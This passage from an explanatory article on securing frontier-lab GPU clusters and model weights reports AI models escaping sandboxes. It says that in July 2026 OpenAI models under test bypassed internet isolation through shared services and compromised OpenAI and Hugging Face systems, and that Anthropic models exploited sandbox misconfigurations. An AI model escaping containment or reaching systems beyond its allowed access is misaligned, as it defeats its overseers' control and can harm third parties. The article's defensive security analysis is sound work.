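- Some higher-risk tasks ran in gVisor.

Saltzer and Schroeder noticed that nobody complains about an extra permission. Expiry dates help because people who still need the access ask for it again, and everyone else loses it without an auditor having to find the extra permission. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to suggest narrow roles to employees who might otherwise have requested a broad one.

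Storage rules can't do much to limit what an approved training job can access, because the job has to load the weights to change them. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* acknowledges that researchers can't train a model unless its weights are on research infrastructure, which then becomes a target. OpenAI proposed encrypting the weights so that only GPUs that had proved their identity could decrypt them. This would protect against a stolen disk or a dishonest administrator, but a hostile program inside the approved job would still have access to the decrypted weights.

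OpenAI also allowed exceptions where research needed them, with other controls to compensate. That is realistic, but OpenAI didn't say how many exceptions it made, so outsiders can't tell how often the rules applied in full.

### Shared services and the incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal security tests bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The tests had no direct internet access, but OpenAI concluded in its technical report that blocking direct access is not enough when a job can reach shared services with wider access.

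Code in a sandbox with no GPU, a read-only /proc and a short list of allowed system calls can still escape through a service that the sandbox shares with other jobs. Most training clusters have shared services for storage, package downloads, job scheduling and monitoring. If every sandbox can reach an unpatched shared service, fixing that service is probably more urgent than trimming GPU commands.

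OpenAI's technical report sets out a stricter design, in which high-risk or untrusted code written by models has to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. In 2024, OpenAI described using gVisor for some risky tasks. Separate network controls at the sandbox and in the cluster limit what the code can reach. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still use, and adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

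Some of these measures were still only planned in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes requirements that the company had "started implementing". Many jobs involving Astra, its next model, were still paused until engineers could move them to the new environments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

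OpenAI reported that the change caused "great cost and delays" to its research, including a two-week pause in some training. It also estimated that monitoring its models' reasoning and actions takes about 20% as much computing power as running those models. An organization with less money would probably have to choose between these measures.

### What Anthropic has done and what it plans

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, from May 2025, describes more than 100 security controls aimed at sophisticated non-state attackers. ASL-3 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy. Two people have to authorize access to model weights, and staff computers may run only approved programs. By then, Anthropic had also introduced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

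Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an effort that began in April 2026 and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. Fewer people and automated accounts have permanent access to systems with model weights or customer data, and internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. The company has also retired some shared services.

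Anthropic acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, especially those that outside organizations run. It now asks organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to block every connection out of the sandbox by default, except the one to the model's interface. The keys for that interface stay outside the sandbox. This is a good rule for any sandbox that doesn't need to download anything, because it leaves very few services to attack.

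Anthropic also searched its recent internal evaluations for escapes. It found none in those that used its own sandbox software, but it did find that models had used configuration mistakes, none of which led to a compromise outside the sandbox. A security commentator's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. Two weeks later, Anthropic wrote that it had extended this monitoring to "most" other internal use of its frontier agents.

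Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in May 2026, lists goals rather than protections already in place. The company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027 and to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. It also planned research into a mock secure research environment, but delayed the first phase from May to September so that staff could work on the broader improvements.

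| Control | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| More than one person approves access to weights | In use in 2024 | In use in May 2025 |
| Outbound connections blocked by default | In use in 2024, stricter from August 2026 | In use in August 2026 |
| Limits or alarms on the amount of outbound data | Volume-based detection in the August 2026 design | Preliminary speed limits in May 2025, lower ones planned |
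| Stronger sandboxes for risky code | Virtual machines required from August 2026, migration then unfinished | High-risk cybersecurity tests moved by August 2026, type of sandbox not given |
| Fewer shared services | Under way in August 2026 | Some retired by August 2026 |

### How a speed limit protects large models

Limits on outbound data rates work because model weights are large. A model with a trillion parameters of two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which a thief could copy in under three minutes over a single 100-gigabit-per-second connection. If the whole cluster can send out only 10 megabytes per second, the same copy takes more than two days, and at 1 megabyte per second it takes 23 days. The delay gives security staff time to notice the theft and stop it.

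A limit on outbound data has to apply to the cluster's total traffic. If each of 1,000 servers may send 1 megabyte per second, a thief who controls all of them can copy a 2-terabyte model in about 33 minutes.

This control suits GPU jobs unusually well because the operator doesn't need to know which driver commands or process files a job uses. It works even if the job takes over its server's kernel, as long as equipment outside that server enforces the limit. But it doesn't protect small secrets, since a password or a description of a new training method fits in one short message.

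### Comparison with RAND's security levels

The US research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels for securing model weights. The first two protect against amateurs and opportunistic attackers. The upper three are more relevant to frontier labs.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of security | Examples of requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
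| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | 2 | Approval by several people, interfaces that make weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output speed, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production |

Anthropic's 2025 controls were aimed at roughly the attackers in SL3, though the company still wanted better protection from sophisticated insiders. Its speed limits resemble an SL4 measure, but they don't put Anthropic at SL4, because RAND warns that extra protection in one area can't make up for a gap in another. *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting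 on SL4. The speaker stressed that no lab states this publicly.

Some of RAND's requirements are hard to meet in GPU training. At security level 3 (SL3), programs that handle weights should contain as little outside code as possible, but a PyTorch job loads dozens of packages. At SL4, the operator should run only approved programs, especially in sandboxes, but a job that uses torch.compile builds new libraries as it runs. An approved list is much easier to maintain on staff laptops, where people compile new programs less often.

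The isolated network in SL5 is harder still. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024, and Anthropic says in its roadmap that it doubts isolated networks will be feasible within one to two years. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first published by a separate group in May 2026, is an attempt to turn SL5 into data center requirements that labs could adopt without losing too much productivity.

A lab can still apply least privilege to much of the work around training. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't require unrestricted access to its weights. Researchers who evaluate a model or generate data with it can send requests through an interface that returns only answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts the weights according to the results. Only the training program and the servers that run the model need the weights. The sandboxes that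 run the model's code don't, and many don't need a GPU either.

RAND's experts disagreed about two controls that labs now use. Some thought weights can't be secure unless very few people, perhaps a few dozen, have access, while others considered such a large cut unnecessary or impractical. Some called output limits extremely useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The size calculation favors output limits as a defense against theft over a network, provided that researchers rarely need to send terabytes out of the cluster.

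These levels cover only the theft of weights. A lab could score well on them and still have an experiment attack another company or tamper with a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to training methods and other know-how. These are spread across code, documents and people's memories, so they can't be locked in one place.

How far labs will go also depends on their competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's 2026 safety policy makes some measures, including a RAND security level, conditional on other companies matching them. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy recommends SL4 for the industry. This is weaker than a promise to reach SL4 by a certain date.

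### What SemiAnalysis found at GPU clouds

Labs rent much of their computing power from specialized GPU clouds. Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues extensively tested 32 clusters from 25 providers for SemiAnalysis, which sells research and publishes ratings of these companies. They used only already public flaws, some more than three years old, and configuration mistakes they found during testing.

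Some GPU clouds run outdated software. One low-rated provider failed all four version checks shown for it, which covered CUDA, Docker, the container program runc and network card firmware. Even a large, highly rated provider can be slow to update its driver. Microsoft Azure passed the checks on its container software but ran an NVIDIA driver older than the recommended minimum.

Platforms that separated customers only with containers were much less secure than those that ran every container in a virtual machine. In the Container Toolkit tests described earlier, the surrounding virtual machine was the boundary left after the container escape.

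The control plane is the software that starts a Kubernetes cluster's jobs and stores its settings. One provider shared a control plane among customers, although the developers of the software it used advised against this, and some of the cluster's software was more than two years out of date. The testers could run code in a second customer account that they also owned. Another customer sold access to language models, so its users' prompts could have been exposed too.

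Another provider collected all customers' measurements in one monitoring system. The dashboard filtered what each customer saw, but the key it used could read every customer's data, including that of banks and a national intelligence agency. Stricter permissions for GPU jobs would not have limited what that key could read.

Partition keys separate servers on an InfiniBand network into groups, much as virtual networks do on Ethernet. Servers that share a key can communicate. One provider had given the testers' cluster its own partition but left the default partition active, and the testers could list 532 machines and connections, including other customers'. Another provider had misconfigured its keys differently, and the testers could see 80 machines, but their own four could not communicate with one another.

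A lab's researchers can't fix this by removing RDMA permissions from their containers, because the network's manager assigns servers to partitions. They can check which machines are visible before loading anything confidential. The provider with the second fault said it had rushed the cluster to the testers before finishing its setup. Customers in a hurry may also get an unfinished cluster.

SemiAnalysis benefits commercially when buyers care about security and its ratings influence them. But providers knew they were giving these clusters to SemiAnalysis and had good reason to impress it, so the faults are unlikely to be worse than those ordinary customers get. The testers report that every provider either confirmed a fix in writing or had its fix checked. One provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword an earlier finding about visible machines. SemiAnalysis kept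 the finding and corrected the month of the test.

The article's title, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, overstates its evidence. ("Neoclouds" are specialized GPU clouds.) In their tests, Nanos and colleagues found serious mistakes at companies with important customers, but they describe individual cases and mostly don't say how many providers made each mistake.

### Why frontier labs rent whole machines

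According to Nanos and colleagues, frontier labs rent bare-metal clusters and generally give the cloud's staff only read access to the cloud's own systems. Because a lab is the only customer on its servers, it doesn't have to worry about another customer exploiting the driver or spying through a shared GPU. It also chooses its own driver version and update schedule. Large training runs fill whole servers anyway, so the lab wastes little capacity.

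Renting whole machines also lets a lab limit the cloud provider's access. On one cluster that SemiAnalysis tested, a single provider key gave full control of every server. In its 2025 commitments for data centers in partner countries, OpenAI said it would approve access directly. The company also needs staff who can manage rented hardware at this level, and its job page *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* lists bare-metal servers and firmware among the team's duties.

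The lab still shares networks and storage with the provider's other customers, and often depends on NVIDIA's BlueField network cards to isolate it from them. By default, whoever administers a server can access its card from that server. On a bare-metal cluster, the administrator is the customer, whom the card is supposed to restrict. A customer's changes to the card's software, like changes to a BMC's firmware, could also remain when the next customer gets the server. NVIDIA offers a stricter mode that blocks access from the server, and Nanos and colleagues advise providers to restrict that access and reinstall the cards' software between customers.

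Even when a lab is the only customer on a cluster, a privileged container may expose another team's unreleased model, though it can't expose another company's data on the same server. Labs therefore also need boundaries between their own projects, especially between risky evaluations and the clusters that hold the weights of their best models.

### Updating drivers during a long run

NVIDIA publishes driver fixes several times a year, while a large training run can last for months. At the Amazon price used earlier, about $33 per server per hour, a 90-day run on 1,000 servers with eight A100s each would cost around $71 million. Stopping for two hours to install a new driver would cost $66,000, or about 0.1% of that. Repeating an hour of work lost since the last save would add $33,000.

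The time lost by stopping a run is therefore a weak reason to leave a serious flaw unpatched for months. A better reason for some delay is that a new driver may slow the job or make it fail, perhaps only when hundreds of servers work together. The lab can first test the update on a few spare servers, then install it everywhere the next time a hardware fault stops the run. There is even less reason to leave shared services unpatched, since the lab can usually update them without stopping the run.

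Most providers in the SemiAnalysis tests were slower than this. Only a handful tracked security notices automatically, and most of the others updated on a fixed schedule, monthly or less often. A provider that has just finished its monthly update when NVIDIA announces a flaw may stay exposed for weeks.

NVIDIA's embargo program reduces this delay. Member companies learn about flaws before the public does and can prepare the update in advance. Nanos and colleagues recommend the program to every GPU cloud. They also describe an argument that such programs are losing value because several people may now find the same flaw at once using AI. Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, calls keeping AI-found flaws on a private list "a waste of time for everybody".

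That argument is strongest for flaws in published source code, which anyone can search with the same AI models. NVIDIA's firmware and libraries are harder for outsiders to examine, so early notice is probably still useful there. Joining is a small burden for a provider compared with a break-in, but the notice helps only if somebody has time to test the update and permission to interrupt customers' jobs.

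### Controls that compensate for broad permissions

A training job with full access to the GPU driver may one day take over its server. If it does, only controls that run outside that server will still matter.

| Control outside the job's server | What it still limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No other customers or unrelated projects on the server | Whose data the job can reach directly | Everything the job was already using |
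| A network that blocks unlisted destinations | Where the job can send data | Attacks on the services it may contact |
| Few shared services, promptly updated | Routes to the rest of the cluster | Flaws nobody has found yet |
| Storage access that expires and needs approval | Which other weights and datasets the job can open | Weights it has already loaded |
| A limit on total outbound data | Theft of large models | Passwords and short descriptions of methods |

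Most organizations should secure the network and shared services first, because mistakes there can undo the separation between servers. Requiring two people to approve access offers limited protection against a malicious program, because the approvers can judge whether a researcher should have access to a model but are unlikely to read every package the training job will load.

Code written by an agent should also run in a virtual machine, as OpenAI now requires for the riskier kinds. A long training run can reasonably go without one if several people have reviewed the code, and the lab controls the whole cluster and updates its drivers promptly.

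### What the labs haven't made public

OpenAI and Anthropic didn't explain in their August 2026 posts how they confine jobs that need a GPU. OpenAI's requirement for virtual machines could mean that each risky GPU job gets a virtual machine with its own GPUs, or it could apply mostly to sandboxes that use only the CPU. The two arrangements would offer very different protection against a flaw in NVIDIA's driver.

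In a 2024 post, OpenAI mentioned that an outside consultancy had tested its research environment, but not what the consultancy found. OpenAI deliberately withholds details of how it detects intruders, and Anthropic redacts parts of its roadmap, both with good reason, since attackers also read these documents.

Labs could publish some of the missing security figures without giving attackers much help. A lab could report, some months afterward, how long its clusters typically took to install a critical driver fix and what share of its GPU jobs ran in privileged containers. The first figure alone would let outsiders tell whether long training runs delay security updates at the labs. An outside auditor could also confirm which RAND security level a lab had reached.
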